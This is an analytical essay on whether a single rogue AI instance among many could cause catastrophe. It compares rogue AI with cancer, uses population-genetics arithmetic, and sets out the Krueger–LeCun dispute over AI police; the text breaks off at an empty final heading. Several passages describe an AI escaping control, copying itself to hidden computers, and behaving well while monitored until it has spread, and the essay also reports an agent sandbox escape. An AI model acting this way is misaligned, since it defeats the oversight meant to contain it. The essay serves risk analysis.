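# Cancer, invasive species and lone attackers as analogies for one rogue AI among many

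## The dispute over a single rogue AI, and how to read the analogies

A rogue AI pursues goals its operators did not approve and resists or evades correction. Companies run many copies of the same AI model at once, and each running copy, or instance, can act on its own. Even if nearly all instances keep to their limits, one may not. The question is whether that one could still cause a catastrophe or whether the other systems and their human operators would contain it.

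Both sides of the dispute draw on cases from outside AI. Cancers start from single cells, a few introduced animals have changed whole ecosystems, and individual traders have done ruinous damage to banks. Yet most lone attackers fail or do limited harm, and many introduced species die out soon after they arrive. Each case involves a defector and a cooperative system. The defector gains or acts at the expense of the system, which it either belongs to or enters, and the system can work together only if most of its members keep to shared limits. Because the outcomes vary so much, people can find a case to support whatever view they hold about AI.

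The dispute is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, an AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But the dispute is no longer purely hypothetical, because in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People on each side saw the incident as support for their view.

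### Krueger's question

David Krueger researches AI safety at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he argued that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The same year, he asked whether a single rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would be fatal to humanity. Much current writing about rogue AI instead describes every copy of a model turning at the same moment after long secret plotting. Krueger grants that this could happen, but he thinks the failure of one instance somewhere is close to guaranteed unless people change course. A user might ask for it, the system might misread a command, or it might just "snap".

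He answers that it depends on what the rogue AI is up against. If it had only humans to beat, he thinks it could bide its time, turn people against each other, or develop better technology at a hidden base. He is less sure it would win if there were other AIs, though they would need to be clever enough to match it and have enough freedom to act. A country that insists on AIs that predictably follow simple orders might lose to an opponent that plans and acts at superhuman speed. Delegating the whole defence to AIs might win, but it would hand power to them. He is also unsure when that process would stop, since people might feel obliged to keep building stronger AIs in case a rogue one was still hiding.

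Krueger gives the example of a scenario exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI in the game went conspicuously rogue, and the players shut AI down internationally, even unplugging the servers. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The shutdown had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with it.

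This is thin evidence, because a game of this sort records what informed people find believable, and the verdict follows largely from how capable they assumed the hidden AI to be. The exercise does bring out the assumption that partial success is worthless. Krueger stated flatly in a forum comment that once a rogue AI is loose, people cannot stop it from improving itself or taking over unless they can track down or contain all the copies. Whether that is right depends on how fast the surviving copies can multiply, which one can calculate.

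### LeCun's AI police

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and later left Meta to found AMI Labs, has argued the opposite for a decade. He made an early version of the argument in a Facebook post that he tagged as not really serious, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun proposed that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. The narrow AI would put all its resources into that goal, while its opponent would have to spend some of its own on taking over the world. Muehlhauser replied that people fear a system that does great harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and that few fear malevolence. He did not address whether a narrow AI could defeat a general one.

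By 2019 LeCun was making the argument seriously. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public exchange in which he wrote that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Tony Zador, his co-author on an article about AI fears, suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the machines they guarded against. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, found this solution terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, interpreted Russell's worry as being that the defenders would have weapons and their values could go wrong in the same way as anyone else's. LeCun replied that he had in mind police rather than an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people.

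Yann LeCun gave the fullest version of the argument in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said superintelligence will arrive gradually rather than as an event. Machines will first be about as clever as a cat, and developers will add guardrails as they make them smarter. Many groups will do this at once, and some will end up with systems that are both capable and controllable. If another system goes rogue, people can use the good ones against it, which LeCun described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He argued that the rogue AI would not outclass the police because breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. As an example, he said other groups reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. In his view, a rogue AI trying to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's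 own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat it like spam.

Much depends on the phrase "similar amounts of computing resources". LeCun claims that rough parity will hold, and if it does, the defenders' numbers should help them. (Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that well-behaved AIs can copy any strategy open to a rogue one, is a related claim.) But the police AIs also have to notice the rogue system in time, have permission to act, and not share its fault. If they are copies of the same model, or come out of the same flawed training, whatever turned one rogue could turn or disable many, which engineers call correlated failure. Bengio's worry is strongest in this case. LeCun's point about many independent developers addresses it, to the extent that the developers really are independent, but his reply about jurisdiction does not.

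Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 award, raised a different objection at a conference in August 2026. In response to the point that defenders may have more resources, he said that an attacker has to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). This is true where a single success is catastrophic. Where an attacker has to spread through many systems before it can do serious damage, the attacker needs a run of successes, and the defenders get more than one chance to stop it.

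LeCun has not changed his position. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents were "totally preventable", that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were leaky and badly designed. He may well be right about the sandboxes, and better ones would reduce how often an AI escapes. But Krueger's question is about what happens after an AI has escaped, which better sandboxes would not change.

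### When a likeness counts as evidence

Neither man has a past case of a rogue superintelligence to point to, so they keep arguing by analogy. Philosophers of science have worked out when such arguments deserve any credence, and Paul Bartha surveys their answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). An argument from analogy compares a source, which people know something about, with a target, which they want to know about. The two share some features, and the arguer infers that the target also has a further feature of the source.

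Counting shared features is a bad way to judge an analogy. Bartha borrows a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. More similarity can even weaken an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is cold like Antarctica today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is the closer match. But cold makes life less likely, so the warmer, earlier Mars is the better candidate.

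The strength of an analogy depends on how the shared features are connected to the outcome within the source. The philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions in 1966: the two domains must share observable properties, the relations within the source must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack the properties essential to those causal relations. In Hesse's view, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed the last condition once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

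Bartha considers Hesse's conditions on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. He based this on the many properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, without knowing of any causal link. Which properties count as essential also depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Bartha replaces Hesse's conditions with two requirements. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the feature being projected, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that these criteria are qualitative, so they can rule an analogy out but cannot express its strength as a percentage.

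LeCun's own comparisons are good practice in reading analogies. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI will become safe the way turbojets did, through decades of fine-tuning. Turbojets improved because engineers could examine each failure and correct the design, and because no single failure was beyond recovery. The analogy therefore holds for AI faults that are visible and limited in their effects. A rogue AI that hides its actions and spreads is neither, so applying the comparison to it assumes what the comparison is supposed to show. In the 2019 exchange he also remarked that a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. He meant that a simple defender could bring down a brilliant machine, but Krueger could use the same remark to argue that one tiny intruder can bring down a large organism with a working immune system. The comparison supports neither of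 them until someone specifies which features of a viral infection cause the death.

The same test applies to the cases that alarmed people cite. Like a rogue AI, a tumour is one unit among many that has broken its limits, but that similarity alone is not evidence of what would happen with a rogue AI. Tumours become dangerous by multiplying, so the comparison applies to AI to the degree that a rogue instance can make copies of itself and keep them running. Cases with the same mechanism should not count as separate confirmations. Tumours, invasive species and computer worms all did their damage by multiplying, so together they support a single argument.

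Bartha also distinguishes between analogies that show an idea deserves investigation and analogies that show it has some degree of probability. One relevant case is enough to justify investigating an idea, but estimating its probability from past frequencies takes much more.

### Survival, takeover and speed

In many of these cases, defectors multiply. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new defectors that each existing one produces. If R is below 1, the line dies out, but it can still do damage first. At R = 0.9, a single defector leads to an average of ten in all, counting itself.

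If R is above 1, a line that starts with one defector can survive, but this is far from certain because the line can die out by chance. Suppose a defector's odds of producing another or being removed are the same at every moment. The number of offspring it leaves then follows a geometric distribution, and at R = 1.1, about 48% of defectors leave none.

Let q be the chance that a line with one founder eventually dies out. This happens if the lines started by all the founder's offspring die out, so q equals the average of q^k over all numbers of offspring k. For the geometric distribution, this average is 1/(1 + R − Rq). Setting it equal to q and rearranging gives (Rq − 1)(q − 1) = 0. For R above 1, the relevant solution is q = 1/R, so the line survives with probability 1 − 1/R.

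At R = 1.1, a single arrival therefore has a 9% chance of starting a line that survives. With ten independent arrivals, the chance that at least one line survives is 61%, since 1 − (1/1.1)^10 is about 0.61. If all ten depend on the same security hole and one patch finishes them all, they are closer to a single arrival. The formula also shows when a line has become established, meaning that chance alone will no longer end it. At R = 1.1, a line that has reached 50 members has less than a 1% chance of dying out.

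The same expression has a more hopeful reading. If defenders stop a fraction c of all new defectors, R falls to R(1 − c), which is below 1 when c exceeds 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.1, stopping slightly more than 9% is enough, but at R = 10 they have to stop more than 90%. So Krueger's requirement that people contain every copy is too strong for a slow-spreading line and nearly right for a fast one.

One might hope that a large majority of well-behaved units would swamp a defector. The Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics, tests this in a simple setting. The population has a fixed size N. At each step one individual reproduces and its offspring takes the place of another at random, and an individual with relative fitness r gets r times as many turns to reproduce as an ordinary one. A single mutant's line takes over the whole population with probability

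(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A single mutant with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1) has about a 9% chance of taking over a population of 1,000. A neutral mutant, which has no advantage, has a chance of 1/N, or 0.1%. Raising the population to a million cuts the neutral mutant's chance a thousandfold but leaves the advantaged mutant's at about 9%. The advantaged mutant takes longer to take over a larger population, but the time grows with the logarithm of N, so a population of a million takes only about twice as long as one of a thousand.

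A large population protects well against defectors that reproduce no better than their neighbours, but hardly at all against those that reproduce better. It can even make matters worse, because a bigger population produces more defectors. Suppose one instance in 10,000 defects. A population of 10,000 then has one defector, whose line has a 9% chance of surviving at R = 1.1. A population of a million has a hundred, and if they are independent, at least one line is practically certain to survive. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore not reassuring by itself. Krueger complains about work that takes comfort from such rates and treats a 1% failure rate as pretty good.

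Both models leave a lot out, and for AI the largest omission is probably the defenders, since nobody in the Moran model notices the mutant. Operators decide which AI instances run, whereas cells copy themselves, so a rogue instance can reproduce faster than the others only if it gets copies running without the operators or persuades them to run more.

Once somebody responds, the outcome depends on how the response time, the delay between the first harmful act and effective action against it, compares with the time the line takes to double. In two days, a line that doubles daily grows from one member to 4, while one that doubles hourly would reach 2^48, about 280 trillion, if nothing limited it. The number of computers it could reach, among other things, would limit it, but a response time still means little without the doubling time. Defenders who act against the hourly line after six hours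 face 64 members, and those who act after one day face about 17 million. Even removing 99% of the hourly line sets it back by less than seven hours.

### Five questions for each case

Between them the dispute, the criteria for analogies and the arithmetic yield five questions to put to any case of one defector against many.

1. How often do defectors arise? Frequent arrivals make up for poor individual odds. LeCun's remarks about leaky sandboxes belong here.
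2. How fast do they multiply, if they multiply at all? This covers both R and the doubling time. A rogue trader has neither, which limits what his case can say about software that copies itself.
3. How visible are they? Response time cannot start to shrink until somebody has noticed. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, puts the power draw of a cluster of 10,000 AI chips at around a million watts, against about 12 for a human brain. An AI that needs such a cluster is hard to hide. The one in Krueger's exercise fitted on a few computers.
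4. Who responds, and how well coordinated are they? LeCun's police belong here, along with the doubts about whether they would share the rogue system's faults or have the freedom to act.
5. How much harm can one unit do? If the answer is "very little", the defector has to multiply before it matters, and containment has time to work. If one unit can do catastrophic harm alone, R hardly matters and Hinton's asymmetry applies in full. Bengio thinks the computing power now available would let a single rogue AI do a lot of damage.

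## Cancer: one cell line against the body

Cancer is the most familiar case of one defector against a large cooperative system. A human body consists of trillions of cells that limit their own growth, and a cancer begins when the descendants of one cell stop doing so. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) call this cheating, defined as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater a fitness advantage. A cell has a fitness advantage when it survives and divides more than its neighbours. The term doesn't imply that the cell has a strategy. Mutations arise by accident, and cells with mutations that speed up division or delay death leave more descendants.

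### The rules that cancers break

Aktipis and colleagues identify five kinds of cooperation that every complex body depends on. Cells divide only when the body needs new ones. They die through a built-in process called apoptosis when they are damaged or surplus. They specialise, so different tissues can do different work. They share food and oxygen, and they maintain the material between them, including the protein scaffolding that holds tissues in place. Cancers can disrupt all five. Their cells multiply without limit, survive when they should die, lose their specialised form, draw blood vessels towards themselves and dissolve the scaffolding around them.

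Ten years later, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, added a sixth rule, that cells stay close to the cells they cooperate with. The original list had no natural place for metastasis, the spread of a cancer to distant parts of the body. The sixth rule also helps explain why bodies need internal policing. Cells that are stuck together cannot move away from a cheat as free-living microbes can, so a body has to find and remove its cheats where they are. Maley and colleagues think this need probably drove the evolution of the immune system.

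By one count, complex bodies have evolved separately at least ten times, among animals, plants, algae and fungi. Biologists have found cancers or cancer-like growths in all of these lineages, so the problem is not limited to animals. It seems to arise wherever a large body is built from units that copy themselves with occasional errors. AI instances differ because copies of software are normally exact. If one instance goes rogue, the cause is more likely to be something it read than a copying error.

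Cheating also has disadvantages for the cell. Many of the genes for cooperation came from genes that helped single-celled ancestors survive, so a cell that breaks them can lose useful responses. For example, healthy cells stop dividing when food runs short, which protects them from damage, but cancer cells often keep dividing. Maley and colleagues describe how fasting can therefore shield healthy cells from chemotherapy drugs that attack dividing cells, while leaving the cancer exposed.

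### One line, from first mutation to spread

Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, reconstructed the early history of one such line from the oesophagus of a dead organ donor. It began with a cell that lost both working copies of NOTCH1, a gene that helps cells in the lining to mature and stop dividing. The lining constantly sheds cells from its surface and replaces them from below, so if a mutant's descendants keep dividing a little longer than neighbouring cells, they gradually displace them.

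This cell's descendants, known as its clone, spread over more than 8.5 square millimetres. Two branches with further mutations then came to dominate separate parts of that area. The oldest donor had another large clone, whose founding cell had a mutation in one copy of TP53, a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them die. Three branches of this clone independently acquired a second TP53 mutation.

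As a clone of mutant cells grows, a further harmful mutation becomes more likely. Suppose such a mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given cell each year. It would take a million years on average to occur in a single mutant cell's line if that line never grew, but about ten years in a clone of 100,000 cells. A clone that has done no harm so far can still be dangerous, because the more cells it has, the more likely one of them is to acquire a worse mutation.

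Neither of these clones was a cancer. Researchers know what happens next from studies of many tumours rather than from one continuous record. A small cluster of cells can live on the oxygen that seeps in from nearby vessels, but a larger one needs its own blood supply. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, built this into a mathematical model in which cancerous cells must reach a threshold number before they can multiply efficiently. The formula 1 − 1/R assumes a constant R, so if R is lower while a line is small, fewer new lines survive than the formula predicts. A copied AI model may not have this handicap, since a single copy is complete and needs only a computer to run on.

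A growing tumour also has to survive the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells called T cells kill those whose fragments look foreign. Mutations can produce such fragments. The tumour cells that survive often display fewer fragments or carry surface molecules that switch T cells off, so the immune system ends up selecting for cells that evade it. AI developers could similarly select for bad behaviour that their monitor misses if they keep retraining a system until the monitor finds nothing.

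Finally, some cells break through the membrane beneath the tissue, enter the blood and settle elsewhere. They often need one another's help to do this. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes mice with a lung cancer made up of two cell types. Neither type could spread alone, but together both did. This cooperation can also break down, because some tumour cells exploit the others and may even drive the tumour to extinction. Copies of a rogue AI might coordinate more easily because they have the same weights, but they would not necessarily pursue the same goal.

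### Most mutant clones never become cancers

Mutant lines of this kind are very common in healthy people. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (2015), Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 small skin samples from four people aged 55 to 73 who were having drooping eyelids corrected. Their method could detect mutations present in only 1% of a sample's cells. Although the skin still functioned, between 18% and 32% of its cells carried a driver mutation, which helps a clone to grow. Each square centimetre contained about 140 such mutations.

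Eyelids get a lot of sun, so the team repeated the study in the oesophagus, which gets none. They examined 844 samples from nine donors aged 20 to 75, none with a known disease of the oesophagus. To find out whether mutations were helping clones grow, they compared mutations that alter a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. If altering the protein made no difference to growth, both kinds would appear in detectable clones about as often as chance predicts. In 14 genes, the protein-altering kind appeared more often than that. NOTCH1 mutations affected 1% to 6% of cells in donors under 40, but about 30% to 80% in five of the six older donors.

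Samples of four and nine people are small, and the proportions varied a good deal between donors. But *Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin*, a review of this research, reports that biologists have found mutant clones with cancer drivers in nearly all normal tissues. According to Ducasse and colleagues, most people also have precancerous growths or small tumours that have not invaded the surrounding tissue, in organs such as the prostate, thyroid, breast and pancreas. Pathologists often discover them at autopsy in people who died of something else.

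As the Moran model would suggest, mutants with an advantage had taken over much of the lining in several of the older donors, yet it still looked normal under the microscope. So defectors can take over a population without the system failing. Some of them may even protect it. About 10% of squamous cancers of the oesophagus have NOTCH1 mutations, a lower share than in the healthy tissue around them. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, report that these mutations help clones spread through normal tissue but impair the growth of tumours. By contrast, TP53 is mutated in over 90% of these cancers but in a minority of normal cells.

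The number of misbehaving AI instances is therefore a poor guide to danger. A fault could spread to most instances and do little harm, while a rarer one that disabled a safeguard could matter much more. Tests of ordinary instances could also miss some dangerous faults. About 31% of squamous skin cancers have small mutations in the gene CDKN2A, but the skin samples showed no sign that such mutations helped clones in normal skin. Martincorena and colleagues suggest that losing the gene gives no advantage until a later stage. Similarly, a fault might become useful to a rogue system only once other faults are in place.

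### How much the immune system contributes

Organ transplants provide the best natural experiment on how much the immune system does to hold tumours back. Recipients take drugs that weaken the immune system to stop it rejecting the new organ. If immune cells were the only thing holding tumours back, these patients should develop cancer at enormous rates.

Transplant recipients develop cancer at about twice the expected rate. Linked transplant and cancer registries in the United States, covering 175,732 transplants between 1987 and 2008, recorded 10,656 cancers among recipients, compared with about 5,081 expected from rates among people of the same age, sex, race and region. That is 1,375 cases per 100,000 people per year instead of 655. *Cancer risks in recipients of renal transplants*, which pools studies of kidney recipients, reports a somewhat higher ratio of observed to expected cancers,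 2.89, though results varied widely between studies.

Individual cancers differed widely from this average. Kaposi sarcoma, caused by a herpesvirus, was 61 times as common as expected in the American data, and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, often linked to another virus, was more than seven times as common. Lung cancer was about twice as common as expected, colorectal cancer was only 24% more common, and breast and prostate cancer were slightly rarer. The immune system seems to be crucial against some cancers, especially those caused by viruses, and much less important against others.

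The doubling is only a rough measure of how much the immune system protects against cancer. It may understate the effect, because the drugs weaken the immune system without removing it. Other factors push the figure up. For example, liver recipients were about 500 times as likely as the general population to be diagnosed with liver cancer in the first six months, probably because many of the diseased livers already contained tumours. Still, the result suggests that the immune system does not provide most of the containment. Much of it must come from limits inside cells and from the structure of tissues, which stop cell lines before any T cell has to act. LeCun's AI police correspond to the immune system, and on this evidence a system that relied on them alone would give up much of its protection.

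### Do bigger bodies get more cancer?

Larger species do not seem to get more cancer than smaller ones, although they should if larger populations produce more defectors. The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not have a drastically different risk of cancer (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, *Peto's Paradox*, 2017). Within a species, though, larger individuals do get more cancer, as is the case for taller people and larger dogs.

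In *Cancer risk across mammals* (2021), Vincze, Colchero and colleagues tested this with zoo records on 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem findings for 11,840 animals. Deaths from cancer ranged from none in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation. Their model predicted that cancer would kill 3.8% of animals in a species whose adults weigh one kilogram and 2.9% in a species whose adults weigh about a tonne. They concluded that large size and long life evolved together with better defences against cancer.

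The result for lifespan is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the same model, the predicted risk rose from 0.9% for an adult life expectancy of one year to 3.7% for 32 years. This fourfold increase was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a sizeable effect. The records are also limited, because zoos control animals' diet and breeding, and veterinarians recorded a cancer only if they thought it had contributed to the death.

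In 2025 other biologists, working with post-mortem records from a wider range of vertebrates, reported that larger species get somewhat more cancer. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) warned in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* that the usual statistical methods often fail to account properly for uncertainty. Lynch (2025) showed some weariness with the dispute by titling a commentary *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. Whether cancer risk rises slightly with body size or not at all, it rises far less than the number of cells alone would predict.

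A cooperative system therefore need not become fragile as it grows. But large animals owe their protection to millions of years of natural selection, because those that died of cancer young left fewer offspring. No comparable process automatically improves a company's safeguards when it goes from running a thousand AI instances to a million, so someone has to improve them as the number grows.

### Tumours that outlive their hosts

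Most cancers die with the body they came from. The mutations that let a tumour hide from the immune system or spread to the lungs are lost, and the next cancer has to acquire its own. Capp and colleagues note one exception, transmissible cancers, in which the tumour cells themselves pass from one animal to another.

The Tasmanian devil, a carnivorous marsupial, has suffered most from contagious cancer. Biologists first recorded the disease in 1996. Devils bite each other's faces when they fight, and the bites transfer living tumour cells, which grow into large facial tumours that usually kill the animal. The tumours are genetically unlike the devils that carry them, because they all descend from the cells of one female that died long ago. The cells display few of the surface molecules that normally mark cells as foreign. Devil numbers have fallen by more than half. In 2014 biologists found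 a second contagious tumour with a separate origin.

This is the closest case in this section to what Krueger fears. One cell in one animal gave rise to a line that threatened an entire species. The line could do this without intelligence, as long as it had hosts that could not recognise it and a route between them. It could then keep spreading after each host died.

Even so, the devils have survived for three decades, and some have recovered on their own. A contagious tumour in dogs has persisted for thousands of years without endangering the species. The threat to softshell clams seems to fall somewhere in between. Aktipis and colleagues report a leukaemia-like disease that affects up to 95% of the clams in some populations in autumn and around 10% during the rest of the year. Biologists have since found that this disease can also pass from clam to clam. Contagious tumours are rare because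 most tumours have no way of reaching another body and the immune system usually rejects foreign tissue. Software can move between computers much more easily, and an AI that did so could take everything it had learned with it.

### Two opposite lessons for AI

People writing about AI have used cancer to support opposite conclusions. In one forum argument, swarms of humanoid robots build power plants, data centres and more robots. Sooner or later, a robot abandons the swarm's goals in a way the others cannot detect. The cause might be an unfamiliar sight that disrupts its reasoning, a corrupted blueprint that produces faulty robots, or an instruction planted by an attacker. If the rogue robot can build others like itself, they take the resources the rest of the swarm needs. Evolution has not eliminated cancer in over 200 million years, so on this view engineers should not expect a permanent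 solution either, and can at best hope to delay the problem for long enough.

The evidence supports the first half of this claim, that defectors constantly appear in large systems of self-copying units. But "sooner or later" applies to any risk that never falls to zero, and what matters is how often it happens. The toll of cancer also doesn't show how good a defence can be. Ducasse and colleagues point out that the body's defences are strongest through the years of reproduction, and natural selection does much less to protect animals after that.

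Another assumption in the argument is that the rogue unit is undetectable. Immune cells struggle with tumours because tumour cells are nearly identical to healthy ones, and the immune cells have no master copy to compare them with. Engineers can check a robot's software against the original. That would expose the corrupted blueprint, but it would miss a robot whose software was intact and whose reasoning had gone wrong because of something it saw or read. This is the most worrying of the routes to failure in the argument.

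The opposite lesson comes from a parable set before animals existed, in which bacteria fear the arrival of a "super-cell" that eats everything and never dies. The super-cell stands for both cancer and superintelligence. But ordinary, limited cells organised themselves into bodies that could detect and suppress such cells, and tumours did not take over the world. Those bodies eventually reached the moon. On this view, a superintelligence should be compared with human civilisation as a whole, and people would do better to improve how they cooperate than to build super-cells of their own.

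This is a good reason not to assume that the most ruthless unit always wins, but it is much less reassuring about any one encounter. Individual animals have died of cancer all along, and it still kills about ten million people a year. One reader of the parable objected that cancers lose to a shortage of resources rather than to normal cells, and this often happens because the tumour kills the host it lives on. Animals as a group survived because others replaced those that died, but humanity has only one civilisation, with no others to replace it if it fails. People also recover from cancer because doctors treat them from outside the body, and nobody is outside civilisation to treat it.

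A further objection to both arguments is that a tumour cannot plan. It acquires its adaptations by accident, usually over decades. A capable AI could work out in advance how it is monitored, behave well until it had copies elsewhere, and avoid destroying the infrastructure it needed, in which case the analogy would understate the danger. Yet planning also helps defenders. Unlike a body, operators can study a threat before it appears, isolate a computer while they investigate, and restore it from a recent backup, provided they notice the problem before the rogue system reaches machines they do not control.

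## Limits built into every cell, and proposals to copy them in AI

Transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system, get only about twice as much cancer as other people, so something besides the immune system must stop most mutant cell lines. Three limits inside cells stop many of them. A damaged cell can die by a built-in process or permanently stop dividing, and even a healthy cell can divide only a limited number of times. Engineers have proposed software versions of all three.

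### How the three limits work

The first limit, apoptosis, depends heavily on p53, a protein encoded by the gene TP53. Healthy cells constantly make p53 and quickly break it down. When a cell's DNA breaks, damage-sensing enzymes alter p53 so that it lasts longer and builds up, and it switches on other genes. One of these genes makes p21, which halts division and gives the cell time for repairs. If the damage is too severe, p53 also switches on genes whose proteins make holes in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The mitochondria's contents leak out and activate enzymes that cut the cell up from within. The cell shrinks and breaks into small packages, which other cells digest.

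The second limit is senescence, in which the cell stays alive but permanently stops dividing. p53 and p21 can cause it, and so can a second pathway, in which the protein p16 keeps another protein, RB, active so that it shuts off genes the cell needs to copy its DNA. *Cellular senescence* (Klaver, Steeneken and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which cells stopped dividing when forced to make an overactive form of RAS, a protein that promotes growth. Rodent cells escaped the arrest if they lost either p53 or p16, but human cells escaped only if they lost both. This extra protection may partly explain why people do not get far more cancer than mice.

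The third limit is on how many times a cell can divide. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead showed that normal human cells stop after roughly 40 to 60 divisions. This was a surprise, because for half a century most biologists had believed that cells in a dish could divide forever. They believed it because Alexis Carrel seemed to have kept heart tissue growing indefinitely, but the liquid he fed it kept adding fresh cells, according to *Combining old and new concepts in targeting telomerase for cancer therapy*.

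The limit comes from telomeres, the caps of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. The enzymes that copy DNA cannot copy the very end, so the caps get shorter at each division, and both daughter cells inherit the shortened caps. Once the caps are too short, the cell reacts as if its DNA were broken, and it stops dividing or dies. Hayflick also froze cells partway through their divisions. According to *Telomere biology*, the thawed cells continued from the count they had reached and stopped at the usual total, so the limit depends on the number of divisions rather than time.

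A limit of fifty divisions works best when something else is also killing cells. If every cell survived, fifty divisions would turn one cell into 2^50, or about 10^15, which is more than the whole body contains. But many cells in a growing tumour die. If deaths hold net growth to 10% per round of division, a line that starts from one cell has only about 117 cells after 50 rounds, and needs about 217 rounds to reach a billion, roughly a cubic centimetre of tumour.

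### Why most moles stay harmless

A mole is a line of mutant cells that grew for a while and then stopped. It usually starts when a melanocyte, a cell that makes skin pigment, gets a mutation in the gene BRAF that leaves a growth signal permanently on. About 80% of moles have this mutation, according to *BRAFV600E induces reversible mitotic arrest in human melanocytes*, and so do more than half of melanomas, the cancers of melanocytes.

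Michaloglou, Vredeveld and colleagues (2005) investigated why moles stop growing in *BRAFE600-associated senescence-like cell cycle arrest of human naevi*. They made human melanocytes produce the mutant BRAF protein in culture. The cells stopped dividing, made p16 and showed an enzyme activity that biologists use as a marker of senescence. Every mole they tested that had been present since birth showed the same activity. Mole cells did not seem to have worn-down telomeres, so they had not simply run out of divisions. Only some mole cells contained p16, which suggests that something else also helps to stop them from dividing.

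The arrest usually lasts. One estimate compares the number of melanomas that show traces of an earlier mole with the number of moles people have. It puts the chance that a given mole on a 20-year-old becomes a melanoma by age 80 at about 1 in 3,200 for men and 1 in 10,800 for women. For a man with 30 moles at 20, the chance that any of them becomes a melanoma by 80 is therefore about 1%. These odds reflect every defence, including the immune system, so they do not show how much senescence contributes.

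Biologists also disagree about whether senescence stops moles from growing. Tran and Rizos (2013), in *Human nevi lack distinguishing senescence traits*, pointed out that the usual markers of senescence also appear in cells that aren't senescent. Ruiz-Vega, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics of nevus development implicate cell cooperation in the growth arrest*, tested the idea in mice. They painted a drug on newborn mice to switch on the BRAF mutation in their melanocytes, and the resulting moles stopped growing within two to three weeks. The team then compared gene activity in individual skin cells with published patterns for senescence. The mole cells looked no more senescent than other skin cells, although the same method did detect senescence in cultured human melanocytes.

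The sizes of the moles supported the same conclusion. They fit models in which cells that have stopped dividing release a substance that makes nearby cells stop too, but did not fit any simple model in which each cell stops independently of its neighbours.

Other evidence supports a limit inside the cell. *Cellular senescence in naevi and immortalisation in melanoma* notes that people who inherit a faulty p16 gene usually have many moles, often large ones, and a higher risk of melanoma. In *Distinct senescence mechanisms restrain progression of dysplastic nevi*, Lorbeer, Rieser and colleagues (2024) sequenced 79 atypical moles and found two groups. The 51 with the common BRAF mutation had longer telomeres and more p16, so their cells had apparently stopped dividing early. The other 28 had shorter telomeres, and eight of them combined a different growth mutation with one that switches on telomerase,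 an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. But long telomeres show only that cells stopped early, not what stopped them, so these results are also compatible with signals between cells.

The difference between the two explanations matters for AI because a limit inside a cell goes wherever the cell goes, while one that depends on neighbours stops working when the cell leaves them. Similarly, if an AI instance behaves well only because other instances check it, those checks would no longer limit a copy that it put on an outside computer.

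### How the limits fail, and what they cost

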